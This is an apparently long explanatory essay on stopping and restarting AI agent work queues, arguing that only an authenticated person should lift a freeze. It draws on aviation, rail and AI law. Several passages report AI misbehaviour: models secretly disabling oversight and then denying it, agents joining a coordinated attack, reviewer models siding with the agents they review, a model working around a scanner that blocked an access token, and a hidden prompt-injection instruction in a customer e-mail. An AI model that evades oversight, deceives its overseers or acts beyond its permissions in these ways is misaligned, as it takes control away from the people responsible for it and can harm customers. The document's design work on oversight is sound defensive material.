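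A timed pause can fail when it doesn't change what people want to do. In January 2016, China began halting stock trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closing the market for the day after a 7% fall. On 7 January, the market reopened after the first halt and reached the 7% limit within minutes. Regulators suspended the system the same day. Many commentators thought it had made the panic worse, because investors hurried to sell before the market closed.

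A timed pause would not have helped at Knight Capital, because the defective program would have resumed placing orders when the pause ended.

### Aircraft and trains

Aviation regulators use evidence rather than a timer to decide when a grounded aircraft may fly again. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a law article on how to halt AI systems, describes the case of the Boeing 737 MAX. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded the aircraft in March 2019, within days of its second fatal crash and before anyone had made a finding about the cause. It lifted the ban 20 months later, with an order that listed the corrections each aircraft needed before it could fly again.

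The grounding had no end date. The aircraft could return to service before the accident investigation was complete, and Perez notes that the same was true when the FAA grounded the Boeing 787 in 2013 because of battery fires. The regulator needed much less evidence to ground the aircraft than to let them fly again. To let them fly, it asked for proof that the owners had removed the risk, which is easier to provide than a complete explanation of the crashes.

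Railways gave many people the power to stop a train. Under the 1898 rules of London's Metropolitan Railway, drivers, guards and gatekeepers all carried detonators, small charges that exploded under a passing wheel to warn the driver. A driver who heard one had to stop and treat the absence of any further signal as a danger signal. If a guard couldn't get a message through, the driver could not take the silence as permission to continue.

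A stopped machine may also need protection from people who don't understand what is holding it in place. In July 2013, an oil train was parked unattended overnight on a slope above Lac-Mégantic in Quebec. Firefighters called to a fire in the lead locomotive shut down its engine, which cut the air supply to the brakes. The train rolled into the town and killed 47 people. Canada's transport department then ordered railways to keep unauthorised people out of the cabs of unattended locomotives and to remove the reverser, the handle that sets the direction of travel.

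### What AI laws require

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers high-risk systems, such as software that assesses job applicants or decides who gets credit. Providers must design these systems so that a person assigned to oversee one can interrupt it with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" and it comes to a halt in a safe state. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment in force since 27 July had postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system.

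The overnight queue would probably fall outside Article 14, because fixing bugs and answering customers' e-mails are not normally high-risk uses. For systems that Article 14 does cover, the Act doesn't define a safe state or specify who may end the halt. Another article requires a company to suspend use of a high-risk system if it has reason to think the system presents a risk, but sets no conditions for resuming.

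This omission is common. Perez examined 40 laws, standards and company policies on AI from the United States, Europe, China, Korea, Vietnam and international bodies. Only seven contain a binding requirement to stop anything, and only three of those provide a way to stop a system that is already running. None specifies who may authorise a return to service, or on what evidence. The table shows the three laws that can stop a running system and three American bills, with their status in early October 2026:

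| Law or bill | Status | Who could stop the system | Who could restart it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Adopted; duties start in 2027 or 2028 | The person assigned to oversee it | Not specified |
| Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | In force | Developers, providers or users, when a central government agency requests it | Not specified |
| Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence | In force since March 2026 | The developer or provider after a serious incident; an agency can also require it | Not specified |
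| AI Kill Switch Act, US Congress | Introduced in July 2026; in a House subcommittee | The developer, on the orders of the Secretary of Homeland Security | Perez reports no rule |
| S.B. 1047, California | Vetoed in September 2024 | The developer | Perez reports no rule |
| PAUSE Act, California | Not enacted | The chatbot's operator | A human moderator |

The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers above a certain size to be able to stop a model from producing output, cut off access, suspend a particular pattern of use and shut the system down. They would also have to preserve the model and its operating data after a stop, which would help whoever later decides whether to restart it.

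The PAUSE Act is the only one of the six that clearly specifies who may restart. If a user of a companion chatbot showed credible signs of a crisis twice within 72 hours, the operator would have had to stop the chatbot from replying until a human moderator had read the exchange in context and decided what to do. The moderator would have been an employee or agent of the operator, so the company would have decided whether to restart its own product.

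Existing American AI rules give no one the power to halt a running system. California and New York require developers to report critical safety incidents, including some in which a model deceives its developer to escape control, but neither state's law gives anyone the authority to interrupt the model. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six technology companies signed in September 2026, is voluntary. It recommends internal controls and outside audits but has no provision for stopping a system.

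Yet the US government did cause an AI service to stop in June 2026. Using export-control powers, it ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, citing a known way around their safeguards. Anthropic couldn't separate its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. It restored access in stages, ending on 1 July, after training a filter that blocked the workaround. As with the grounded aircraft, the return followed a specific correction. But the FAA has established legal powers and procedures, whereas the government never published its order to Anthropic or stated the order's legal basis.

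### The framework in *The Law of Stop*

Perez argues that a stop button is only one part of a working stop, and proposes four questions for judging any arrangement:

- What can somebody technically stop, how quickly, and with what side effects?
- Who has the authority to stop it?
- What evidence is enough to justify a stop?
- Whose knowledge counts in that decision?

The answers get more complicated from one technology to the next. Anyone who sees a person caught in an escalator can press the stop button. In a chemical plant, a sudden stop can cause an explosion or a toxic leak, so trained staff follow a fixed sequence. On a railway, stopping one train affects those behind it. With AI agents, control is divided among the model's developer, the company that uses it and the owners of the computers, and none of them can stop everything alone. The agent may also work around the stop.

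Perez uses six scenarios to show how a stop can fail:

| Scenario | Why the stop fails |
|---|---|
| An agent sells a client's investments | It trades faster than the client can read the confirmations, and the trades are hard to reverse |
| An agent lets a connected oven overheat | The only person at home is a child without an account |
| An agent diverts power from plants that produce drinking water | Stopping the agent doesn't restart the plants, which take days to recover |
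| A system gets around a safeguard and causes a catastrophe | Evidence is scarce and the system resists |
| An assistant drifts away from its task | Each step looks reasonable, so no single one justifies a stop |
| A pilot continues an unstable landing approach | The pilot could break off the landing and is required to, but doesn't |

The last scenario is well documented. Crews break off only about 3% of unstable approaches, so an operator can have the authority, the means and a clear duty to stop, and still carry on. Only the drinking-water scenario covers what happens after a stop.

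Perez also cites a real agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and gave a stranger administrator rights because the stranger had changed his display name to the owner's. Perez concludes that a system must authenticate stop commands. Restart commands need at least as much protection, since a forged one can restart a harmful system.

Perez examined 1,213 incidents from a public database of AI harms to find out how AI systems stop in practice. Nothing stopped the system in 972 of them. Of the 241 stops, only 32 came from a technical cut-off inside the system. The rest came from companies, regulators, courts and service providers. In 35 incidents with autonomous systems, a stop would have been possible but was missing, and 30 of these lacked the technology rather than the legal authority.

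These figures need some caution because two language models did the initial classification, and they agreed on what had stopped the system in about 80% of cases but on whether a stop had been feasible in only about 60%. The database also contains few stops that worked so well that nobody reported an incident. The analysis covers what stopped each system, not who restarted it or whether the harm came back, so it can't show whether people make better restart decisions than software.

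Perez proposes that an emergency order from a public authority should list the conditions for resuming and name who may certify that the company has met them. The order should also expire after a short period unless the authority shows again that it is necessary. The expiry limits how long officials can keep somebody else's business closed without justifying themselves. It provides no evidence that the system has become safe, so it is not an argument for restarting on a timer. A company that freezes its own queue has less need of this protection.

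### When the stop does harm

A stop can also hurt people who depend on the system. California's S.B. 1047 would have required developers to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure, and Perez found only one other proposal that accounts for the downsides of stopping. When Anthropic withdrew its two models, customers whom the government's order didn't cover lost access too.

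A stop can cause harm that continues after it ends. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the US government imposed a six-month ban on deepwater drilling. A court blocked the ban because it treated every rig as equally dangerous, and the government then issued a second one. Drilling rigs left the Gulf of Mexico, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt. Perez cites research estimating that the Gulf Coast lost about 60,000 jobs, although the effects of the ban are hard to separate from those of the spill.

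This objection is a good reason to keep a stop narrow and to have somebody available who can end it, but it is a weaker argument for automatic restarts. In the drinking-water scenario, a program that restarted the agent after an hour could cut the power to the plants again. The population would need water from a source that doesn't depend on the agent. Similarly, if some overnight customers might need urgent help, such as blocking a stolen payment card, the company should give them a phone number that reaches a person during a freeze.

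## Should only a person be able to lift the freeze?

The overnight supervisor froze the queue at 02:43 without asking anyone, and the queue then stayed frozen until the operator acted at 07:43. The rule behind this arrangement has two halves:

- The supervisor may change the freeze record from "running" to "frozen" by itself.
- Only a named person may change it from "frozen" back to "running", using an account that neither the workers nor the supervisor can use.

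Only a person may lift a freeze, even for one worker or one kind of job. A timer counts as software, so it may not lift one. This rule doesn't affect restarts, retry delays or circuit breakers, because none of them creates a freeze. Automatic checks may still refuse to start a queue after a person has released it.

Software needs the power to freeze the queue because people sometimes fail to act even when they are present. In February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in Somerville, Massachusetts, got caught in the steps, and died ten days later. Perez recounts that riders passed the trapped man for more than 20 minutes without pressing the marked stop button beside them.

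A mistaken freeze usually only delays work, so unfreezing should be harder than freezing, but that doesn't show that a person has to do it. The argument for requiring a person has four premises.

### A quiet queue is no evidence of repair

A frozen queue produces no errors whether or not the fault remains, so a program that watched only for errors might treat the fault as gone when it is still there.

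Bayes' rule, which gives the effect of new evidence on a probability, makes this exact:

P(fault | quiet) = P(quiet | fault) × P(fault) / P(quiet)

Suppose there is a 40% chance at the time of the freeze that the fault will still be there when the queue restarts. No jobs run during the freeze, so the queue will be quiet whether or not the fault remains. P(quiet | fault) and P(quiet) are therefore both 1, and by Bayes' rule the chance is still 40%, even after five hours of quiet.

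Quiet does count as evidence when jobs are running. If a remaining fault would visibly spoil each job with probability e, and n jobs in a row go well, then

P(fault | n good jobs) = p(1 − e)ⁿ / (p(1 − e)ⁿ + 1 − p)

where p is the chance before those jobs ran. With p = 40% and e = 20%, ten good jobs lower the chance of a fault to 6.7%, and twenty lower it to 0.8%.

The chance that the fault is still present may also fall over time, because some faults, including most provider outages, end by themselves. An operator learns this about outages from records of earlier ones, not from the lack of new failures during the freeze. Other faults don't end by themselves, and a customer list that was faulty at 02:43 will still be faulty at 07:43.

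A program could solve the problem by running tests. The supervisor can replay worker 5's jobs in a sandbox, a sealed copy of the system from which no e-mails get out. Suppose a remaining fault would show up in only 70% of replays, because the model words its answers differently each time. Three clean replays would then lower the chance that a fault remains from 40% to 1.8%. This objection is correct, so the first premise rules out lifting a freeze on a timer, but not lifting it after a good test.

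The test has to include whatever set off the fault, though. Suppose the cause was a hidden instruction in one customer's e-mail, and the supervisor tries 20 ordinary jobs that each have a 1 in 300 chance of containing something similar. If all of them go well, the chance that the fault remains falls only from 40% to 38%. The sandbox may also differ from the real system in a way that matters. Perez notes that models in shutdown experiments often suspect they are being tested, and such a model may behave better in the sandbox than outside it. Replays are still worth running, and the supervisor can run them without lifting the freeze while the operator is on the way to a computer.

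### The worker shouldn't judge its own conduct

Workers are poor judges of their own work. Park and Choi's website agent, for example, claimed progress in every cycle. Perez also cites experiments in which models secretly disabled their oversight and then denied doing so.

A separate model could make this judgment, and some evidence suggests it would do better than a person. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask its user to approve commands by default. In "auto mode", a classifier (a program that sorts commands into acceptable and dangerous) makes most of these decisions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that auto mode matched or outperformed human approval in staged attacks and in an analysis of real sessions. In one test with 1,053 dangerous commands, people stopped 143 (13.6%) and the classifier stopped 937 (89%), according to Hyrax, a software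 site that reported Anthropic's figures.

Anthropic sells the product and published the comparison. The test was also about whether to run a single command, which is easier to judge than whether somebody has repaired a fault. But the gap is so large that an operator shouldn't assume a person will be the better check.

The main reply to this objection is that a supervising model may fail in the same way as the workers. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, joined a single attack on another company in July 2026. About 95% of the agents involved ran on the same model, so their decisions were far from independent. They had also been exchanging messages, so it is hard to tell how much a shared weakness led them to join and how much they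 persuaded one another. The agents were taking a security test in which many tasks were impossible, so the incident doesn't show how often workers that answer e-mails would fail together.

METR's difficulties with its own investigation are a closer parallel to a supervising model. The records were too long for people to read, so METR's investigators analysed them with agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. These reviewers often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were reviewing. In one case, a reviewer didn't make clear that an agent's action was plainly deceptive. A second reviewer then suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, partly because other agents had approved the action. METR caught no reviewer lying but couldn't rule it out.

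Adding more reviewers doesn't solve this. Suppose a share c of faults would fool every reviewer, and each reviewer independently misses a share m of the rest. The share of faults that k reviewers all miss is

c + (1 − c)mᵏ

With m = 11%, the classifier's miss rate in Anthropic's test, and an invented c of 5%, one reviewer misses 15.5% of faults, two miss 6.1% and three miss 5.1%. Adding more reviewers would never bring the miss rate below 5%. If all their mistakes were independent, three reviewers would miss only 0.13%.

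A model from another developer would probably share fewer mistakes with the workers, especially if it saw only the mail server's records and not the workers' reasoning. But c is hard to measure, because when all the reviewers make the same mistake, they agree with each other, so nothing looks wrong.

A person's view isn't automatically independent either. METR's reviewing agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and the investigators had to rely on it substantially. An operator who reads only a model's summary before lifting a freeze may be repeating the model's decision.

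### The automatic rules have already run out

A freeze usually means the supervisor's other automatic remedies have failed or don't fit the situation, so the supervisor cannot use a rule to decide when it is safe to continue.

Fernandez (2026), in *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty*, builds a similar distinction into a formal design. The system measures drift, which is how far an agent has moved from an approved baseline. It then sorts halts into two kinds:

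- Transient: the drift goes over a limit but returns below it within a set time. The software may try to recover and resume.
- Persistent: the drift stays over the limit for the whole of that time, or the recovery attempts fail. Only a registered person may resume the work, by signing a decision.

The software may never change its own baseline, because it could then clear any alarm by redefining what is normal. If the overnight supervisor reset its e-mail baseline at 02:50 from the previous ten minutes of data, worker 5's wrong recipients would no longer stand out.

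Fernandez proves that every halt ends in either automatic recovery or a signed decision. The result follows mostly from the definitions, and the proof assumes that a person is available to sign. None of the 3,812 halts in a simulation remained unresolved, but the simulation used a simple stand-in for the language model. It is therefore better evidence that the program follows its own rules than that those rules suit real workers.

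The time allowed before a halt counts as persistent also needs to fit the model. Five of the six open models Fernandez tested drifted over the limit within 500 steps. The number of steps this took was stable for each model but differed by a factor of up to 1.7 between models, so an operator who switches models should measure it again. While the queue is frozen, old readings can drop out of a rolling average with no new ones arriving, which would make the drift appear to fall although nothing had changed.

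One objection to this premise is that some freezes have trivial causes. If a network fault hides the workers from the supervisor for three minutes and then clears, the supervisor may learn exactly what happened, and waiting until morning would be wasteful. The operator can then write a rule for resuming after such faults before the next one occurs. The software shouldn't make up the rule during the freeze, because a language model can produce a plausible reason to resume in almost any situation.

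### Somebody has to answer for the decision

If customers receive more wrong e-mails after the queue restarts, they and the company's managers will want to know who decided it was safe. Unlike a program, a person who expects that question has a job or reputation to lose, and so has a reason to examine the evidence first.

However, a decision can be wrong even when a named person makes it. Fernandez acknowledges that a person with a valid key can sign a malicious decision, and that the signature then proves only who made it. Well-meaning people also make mistakes under pressure, as Knight Capital's engineers did when their attempted fix increased the losses.

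A more serious objection is that the person may take the blame without having any real control. Perez uses Elish and Hwang's term for someone in this position, a "liability sponge", and describes three common weaknesses of human overseers:

- They defer to a machine even when it is wrong.
- They also override it when it is right.
- Their attention fades when a process rarely needs them.

Perez also cites Green's study of 41 policies that require people to oversee algorithms. Green concluded that the policies make the algorithms look legitimate by promising a check that people can't perform. An operator who gets a page at 02:43 with an "unfreeze" button and no evidence couldn't perform such a check either. The fourth premise therefore holds only if the operator has the evidence, enough time to study it and the freedom to refuse.

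A named manager can also approve an automatic rule in advance and answer for what it does, so someone can be accountable for an unfreeze even if nobody is awake when it happens. This premise therefore supports making a person accountable for every unfreeze, but not necessarily having a person examine each case.

### The ranking in ASP

The Agent Status Protocol takes this second view. It includes states that restrict an agent, such as "under review", "sandboxed" (working with reduced permissions) and "quarantined". ASP ranks the operator above guardrails, which are programs that screen agents' behaviour, and guardrails above the agent itself. Only a component of the same or higher rank may clear a restriction:

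| Who set the restriction | Who may clear it |
|---|---|
| The agent itself | The agent, a guardrail or an operator |
| A guardrail | A guardrail or an operator |
| An operator | An operator |

This prevents an agent from releasing itself after somebody else has restricted it. But Gosmar and colleagues define an operator as either a person or "software acting on a human's behalf", such as a supervisor. They describe a sequence in which software makes the whole decision:

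1. A monitoring agent suspects prompt injection and sets another agent to "under review".
2. A coordinator agent, which has the rank of operator, compares the alert with other alerts and with the suspect's health and jobs. It may also question the suspect.
3. The coordinator quarantines the suspect, reduces its permissions or returns it to normal.

The alternative to requiring a person is to let a coordinator lift the freeze. Its main advantage is speed, since a coordinator could clear a false alarm in seconds. That matters for vague detectors, which can raise several false alarms a night.

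The design has three weaknesses as a way to handle freezes. The coordinator may run on the same model as the suspect and share its mistakes. An attacker's text could also influence the coordinator when it questions the suspect. Finally, a person and a coordinator have the same rank, so under the general rule a coordinator could clear a quarantine that a person had set. A company could fix this by adding a separate rank for people above the one for software operators. Gosmar and colleagues haven't yet tested the sequence, even in simulation.

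### What waiting costs

The four premises rule out timers, self-release and rules that software generates during the freeze. They don't settle whether a well-tested program might sometimes be better than a person who arrives hours later, which depends on the downsides of each.

Suppose waiting costs $200 an hour and the person takes five hours, so the wait costs $1,000. Restarting the queue with the fault still present costs $50,000. Write p₁ for the chance that the fault remains if software unfreezes the queue at once, and p₂ for the chance that it remains after a person has reviewed the queue and released it. Waiting pays if

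(p₁ − p₂) × $50,000 > $1,000

which means that the review has to lower the chance of a remaining fault by more than 2 percentage points. If the chance starts at 40%, even a mediocre review should manage that. With other numbers, the threshold can be much higher or lower:

| Wait | Cost per hour | Loss from a wrong restart | The review must lower the chance by more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | $200 | $50,000 | 2 points |
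| 30 minutes | $200 | $50,000 | 0.2 points |
| 5 hours | $200 | $1,000,000 | 0.1 points |
| 5 hours | $200 | $5,000 | 20 points |
| 5 hours | $5,000 | $50,000 | 50 points |
| 5 hours | $200 | $1,000 | 100 points, which is impossible |

Automatic lifting is better in the last row whatever the person does. It is also better in the row above if the chance of a fault starts at 40%, because no review can lower a 40% chance by 50 percentage points. The second row shows that an operator who finds these delays unacceptable should first try to get a person to the queue sooner.

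Good tests can also make it better to lift the freeze automatically. After the three clean replays, the chance that a fault remained was 1.8%, so an immediate restart has an expected loss of about $880, slightly less than the $1,000 for waiting. But this result depends heavily on assuming that a fault would show up in 70% of replays. If it would show up in only half, three clean replays leave a 7.7% chance of a fault and an expected loss of about $3,850. The supervisor can estimate the rate only if it reproduced the fault several times before the repair, so a fault it can't reproduce is a strong reason to wait.

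The loss from a wrong restart is also hard to estimate, and rare disasters can dominate it. If 1% of wrong restarts cost $5 million and the rest cost $50,000, the average is almost $100,000 and the threshold falls from 2 points to 1.

The quality of the review matters as much as its cost. Suppose that the detection rates from Anthropic's test applied to freezes, and that a review which finds the fault prevents the whole loss. With a 40% chance of a fault, the expected costs would be:

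| Who reviews the queue | Expected loss | Cost of waiting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person who finds 13.6% of faults | $17,280 | $1,000 | $18,280 |
| A model that finds 89% | $2,200 | almost nothing | about $2,200 |
| Both, with independent mistakes | about $1,900 | $1,000 | about $2,900 |

On these figures, using the model alone is cheapest. Adding a person would lower the cost only if that person found more than 45% of the faults the model missed.

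But the rates probably don't carry over, because the people in that test were answering a long series of prompts. According to Hyrax, they stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Hyrax also reports that Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the agent's plans. A rejection isn't necessarily correct, but the contrast suggests that people look more carefully at an occasional large decision than at frequent small ones. A freeze that happens once a month is more like a plan than a prompt. The table still gives a useful standard, because a person who approves whatever the supervisor recommends adds $1,000 to the cost without preventing anything.

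### When it is dangerous to stop

Suppose that workers read messages from elderly customers' alarm buttons and decide whether to call an ambulance. A five-hour freeze could kill someone, which is a reason to let software lift the freeze.

A better solution may come from chemical plants, where a sudden stop can also be dangerous. Perez describes automatic safety systems that bring the plant to a predefined safe state when a measurement crosses a limit. In many plants, a loss of power also moves the process towards that state.

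The alarm queue also needs a safe state, one in which alarms still get a response. An ordinary program without a model could forward every alarm to a call centre while the workers stay frozen, so that customers get help and a person has time to investigate. If the company has no such fallback, waiting for a person may do so much harm that lifting the freeze automatically is better, but that is mostly a reason to build the fallback before using the workers.

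The fallback program also needs protection, so the agent workers should have no access to it or its settings. In 2017, investigators found malicious software in a Saudi petrochemical plant that could reprogram the controllers that bring the plant to a safe state. They discovered it only because it accidentally shut the plant down.

### When the cause is a known outage

A circuit breaker should handle most provider outages, but a supervisor may still freeze the queue if it can't identify the cause at first. Suppose it freezes the queue at 02:30, the provider reports an outage at 02:40, and trial calls succeed at 02:55. A person would have little left to investigate, so software can reasonably lift the freeze.

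A second fault may be present at the same time as the outage. If worker 5 started e-mailing the wrong customers shortly before the outage, the end of the outage would not mean that problem was fixed. The freeze record should therefore list each reason for the freeze separately. The supervisor may clear the provider outage, but the queue stays frozen as long as any other reason remains.

The evidence also has to come from outside the workers. A successful trial call or a report from the provider qualifies, but a worker's claim that its errors came from the outage does not.

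### When there are thousands of small freezes a day

Some systems stop an agent before every risky action. If a company's agents trigger 2,000 such stops a day and each takes two minutes to review, the reviews take about 67 hours a day and require more than eight full-time reviewers. The company would probably hire fewer people and let them rush the reviews.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the result "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. The strict rule works poorly here because it appears to keep people in control while reviewers approve almost everything.

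These stops are better treated as holds on single actions, which software may release. For example, *Faramesh* (2026), a proposed control system for agents, compares each action with a written policy and the current state of the system, then permits, denies or defers it. A person's decision, a timeout or new information can resolve a deferred action. Even a person's approval only changes the recorded state, and the system then checks the action against the policy again.

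A person still has a role when holds keep happening. If the classifier blocks an action three times in a row or 20 times in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking its user for approval. Similarly, the overnight supervisor could let software release single held e-mails, but freeze the queue and page someone if five are held within ten minutes.

### When the operator has less information than the software

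The person on duty may never have seen the customer database, while the automated supervisor has records of thousands of jobs. There is a precedent for trusting the machine in aviation, where Perez notes that certified flight-control systems can take control away from the pilots. But engineers set and test the limits of those systems before the aircraft flies, and the systems may have to act within seconds. When a queue freezes, the problem is usually unfamiliar and there are hours to solve it.

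After a 2012 fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery, California adopted refinery rules that let any employee recommend a shutdown but allow only the qualified operator in charge of the unit to order one. Similarly, the power to unfreeze a queue should go to someone who understands the work. The first person paged may only be able to keep the queue frozen and call that colleague.

Software can also keep a veto. If a person releases the queue but the replays still send e-mails to the wrong addresses, the supervisor should refuse to start it, as *Faramesh* would. The queue then needs both a person's approval and a passing test to restart, so a tired person can't restart it with a fault that the software can detect. But a faulty test can keep a healthy queue frozen, so a second person should be able to override the veto.

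### Exceptions to fix in advance

The strict rule is right for freezes whose cause is unknown or that follow a harmful action. A few exceptions survive these cases:

| Situation | What software may do | What it needs first |
|---|---|---|
| A provider outage caused the freeze | Lift the freeze | The provider's report, successful trial calls and no other reason on the record |
| The supervisor briefly lost contact with the workers | Lift the freeze | Complete logs for the gap and no unexplained side effects |
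| The supervisor held a single, low-cost action | Release that action | A pass under a written policy, with a limit on the number of releases |
| It is dangerous to stop the service | Start a fallback program without a model | A recent test of the fallback; the workers stay frozen |

The operator should write each exception down before anyone needs it. A good exception has six parts:

1. It names one cause that the supervisor can recognise.
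2. It specifies a test that would probably fail if the fault were still there, and that doesn't rely on the workers' reports.
3. It limits the possible loss, for instance by allowing at most 20 e-mails in the first hour.
4. It allows one automatic release a night, so that a second freeze always goes to a person.
5. It names the manager who approved it and the date when that approval runs out.
6. It is stored where neither the workers nor the supervisor can edit it.

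Before an exception takes effect, the supervisor can go through a trial period in which it records what it would have done at each freeze while a person makes the real decision. The operator then compares the two. The exception has to be right in about 150 freezes in a row to show with 95% confidence that it would be wrong less than 2% of the time. A system with thousands of small holds a day can collect that many in a morning. A queue that freezes once a week would need almost three years, and the company will probably have replaced the model several times by then. For rare freezes, an operator therefore can't rely on the record alone, and an exception is justified only if the cause is simple enough to test directly.

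## How should a person check and restart a frozen queue?

None of the exceptions applies to the overnight queue, because it froze after a harmful action with an unknown cause. Suppose the first person on duty acknowledges the page at 02:47 and calls the colleague who looks after the customer database. That colleague is the operator who will decide about the restart. The operator starts work at 06:15 and has seven things to do:

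1. Find out what happened.
2. Sort the jobs by how far they got.
3. Put right the harm to customers.
4. Remove the cause and test the repair.
5. Discard jobs that no longer make sense.
6. Restart one worker with reduced permissions.
7. Add the other workers in stages.

### Finding the cause

The operator should work from records that the workers couldn't edit: the queue's lease records, the gate's log, the mail server's log and the logs in separate storage. Suppose the records give this timeline:

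- 02:10: worker 3 hangs.
- 02:38: a program outside the queue imports a new customer list.
- 02:40: worker 5 looks up addresses in the list and starts to email the wrong customers.
- 02:43: the supervisor freezes the queue.

The import seems the likely cause, but the timing could be a coincidence. The operator compares the new list with the previous day's and finds that every e-mail address has moved down one row. If this shift is the cause, each wrong e-mail should have gone to a customer one row away from the right one, and all four did. Other workers that used the list after 02:38 should have made the same mistake, and the gate is holding a draft from worker 2 with the wrong address. Worker 3 hung before the import, so its fault is probably unrelated.

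An operator who can't find the cause may still be able to remove the risk, as the FAA required before the 737 MAX could fly again. Here, the company could restart the bug fixes but take the e-mail tool away from all eight workers until somebody explains the wrong addresses.

### Sorting the jobs

The operator then divides the jobs into four groups:

| Group | How to recognise it | What to do |
|---|---|---|
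| Done | A worker finished it without using the faulty list | Nothing |
| Not started | No worker has ever held a lease on it | Leave it in the queue |
| Half done | A worker held a lease on it at 02:43 | Compare it with the outside world |
| Suspect | A worker marked it as done but used the list after 02:38 | Check it in the same way as a half-done job |

At most eight jobs are half-done, one for each worker. Which jobs are suspect depends on when the fault began, not when the alarm went off. Workers finished about three jobs between 02:38 and 02:43, so the operator can check them all. If the import had run at 22:43, about 120 jobs would be suspect.

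For a half-done job, the main question is whether its side effects took place. The worker's record can't settle this, because it may lack the last e-mail. The gate and the mail server can usually answer the question together:

| Gate's log | Mail server's log | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| No request | Nothing | Run the job again from a clean copy |
| Request held | Nothing | Correct or delete the draft |
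| Request released | Customer's mail server accepted the e-mail | Mark the e-mail as sent, and don't repeat it |
| Request released | Nothing, or still trying to deliver | Cancel any delivery attempts, then treat the e-mail as possibly sent |

If nobody can tell whether an e-mail arrived, the operator has to decide whether it would be worse to send it twice or not at all. A second apology is mildly embarrassing, so resending it may be better than leaving the customer without an answer. For a refund, the operator should ask the bank whether it went through and wait for the reply. Some frameworks repeat finished actions when they resume, so the next worker should get a new run with a list of the side effects that have already happened, and the gate should refuse to repeat them.

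### Repairing the damage

The operator writes to the four people who received the wrong e-mails and to the customers who should have received them. A person should write these messages because the workers are still frozen and another mistake would be hard to excuse. If the e-mails contained personal data, the company may also have to report the mistake to a regulator. In the UK and the EU, the deadline is normally 72 hours after the company discovers the mistake.

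Restoring the old customer list removes the immediate cause, but the same import may run again at 02:38 the next night, so the operator must also repair it or switch it off. The supervisor then replays worker 5's jobs in the sandbox with the corrected list. Before the restart, somebody must also check that worker 7, which never sent confirmation that it had stopped, is no longer running.

Some of the waiting jobs will have gone stale. A reminder about a 06:00 delivery is useless at 07:43, and a customer who wrote three times during the night needs only one reply. If every job has an expiry time, software can list the expired ones for the operator to discard.

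### Restarting with one worker

At 07:43, the operator narrows the freeze to exclude worker 2. This worker may read the database and draft e-mails, but the gate holds each e-mail until the operator has read it. Its first jobs should be replies to customers, to test whether the customer list is now correct. Bug fixes would succeed even if the list were still wrong, because they don't use it.

If a remaining fault would spoil one job in five, as assumed earlier, ten good jobs would lower its probability from 40% to 6.7%. One worker would take two hours to finish ten jobs, while all eight would take 15 minutes. The gate would hold e-mails from eight workers just as securely as from one. But a fault that the gate doesn't cover, such as overwriting files, would happen on all eight workers, and the operator would have up to 40 jobs an hour to read.

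A reasonable plan is to run one worker for an hour, four for the next hour and then all eight. The operator should write down beforehand what each stage has to achieve, for instance that every recipient is correct and no e-mail goes out twice. If a stage fails, the operator freezes the queue again.

### Working off the backlog

Five hours at 30 jobs an hour leave 150 jobs waiting. If B is the backlog, c the number of jobs the workers can finish per hour and a the number that arrive, the time to clear the backlog is

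T = B / (c − a)

With all eight workers and 30 new jobs still arriving each hour, that is 150 / (40 − 30), or 15 hours. The five-hour freeze therefore delays work until 22:43. With fewer workers the result is much worse:

| Workers running | Jobs finished per hour | What happens to the 150 jobs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | Backlog grows by 25 an hour |
| 4 | 20 | Backlog grows by 10 an hour |
| 6 | 30 | Backlog stays at 150 |
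| 7 | 35 | Backlog clears in 30 hours |
| 8 | 40 | Backlog clears in 15 hours |

Under the staged plan, the backlog reaches 185 by 09:43 and clears at 04:13 the next morning. Running cautiously for two hours adds five and a half hours to the recovery, which could tempt the operator to skip the first stages.

The operator can reduce this pressure by admitting less new work. If the queue accepts only urgent jobs, and these arrive at 10 an hour, eight workers clear the backlog in 5 hours instead of 15. During the first stage, the backlog grows by only 5 an hour. Discarding stale jobs also shortens the recovery. With all eight workers running and 30 jobs arriving an hour, each discarded job saves six minutes, so discarding 40 cuts the recovery from 15 hours to 11.

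A new job at the back of a queue of 150 waits almost four hours even with eight workers running. The company should take urgent jobs first, tell other customers how long the delay will be, and reject jobs that would be stale before a worker reached them. It could also add workers. Twelve would clear the backlog in five hours, but they might overload the company's test server and would give the operator more work to check.

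### Making sure that a person decided

Only a named person may lift the freeze, but a login proves only that somebody or some program used that person's account. If the operator's laptop also runs a coding agent and the browser is already logged in to the queue's controls, the agent may be able to lift the freeze. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that worked around a scanner that had blocked its use of an access token.

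Three measures make it much harder for software to take the decision:

- A credential that no agent can reach. A small security key that the operator has to touch works well if the operator never plugs it into a computer that runs agents.
- A separate channel. The operator confirms the decision on another device, which displays exactly what the approval covers. Otherwise an infected laptop could show "restart worker 2" and submit "restart everything".
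- Two people for grave cases, such as a suspected attack or a queue that makes large payments. Each should look at the evidence before hearing the other's opinion.

A gate for side effects doesn't by itself ensure that a recorded approval came from the operator. Khan leaves that to whoever installs SoundGate.

### The Accountability Proof Block

Fernandez proposes a record for such decisions, the Accountability Proof Block, in a preprint from September 2026. It has three parts:

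- System evidence: the agent's drift from its approved baseline, the time, the cause of the halt, a unique number for the event, and hashes of the baseline and of the log up to that point.
- Human decision: the person's name, the decision, the reason and the scope.
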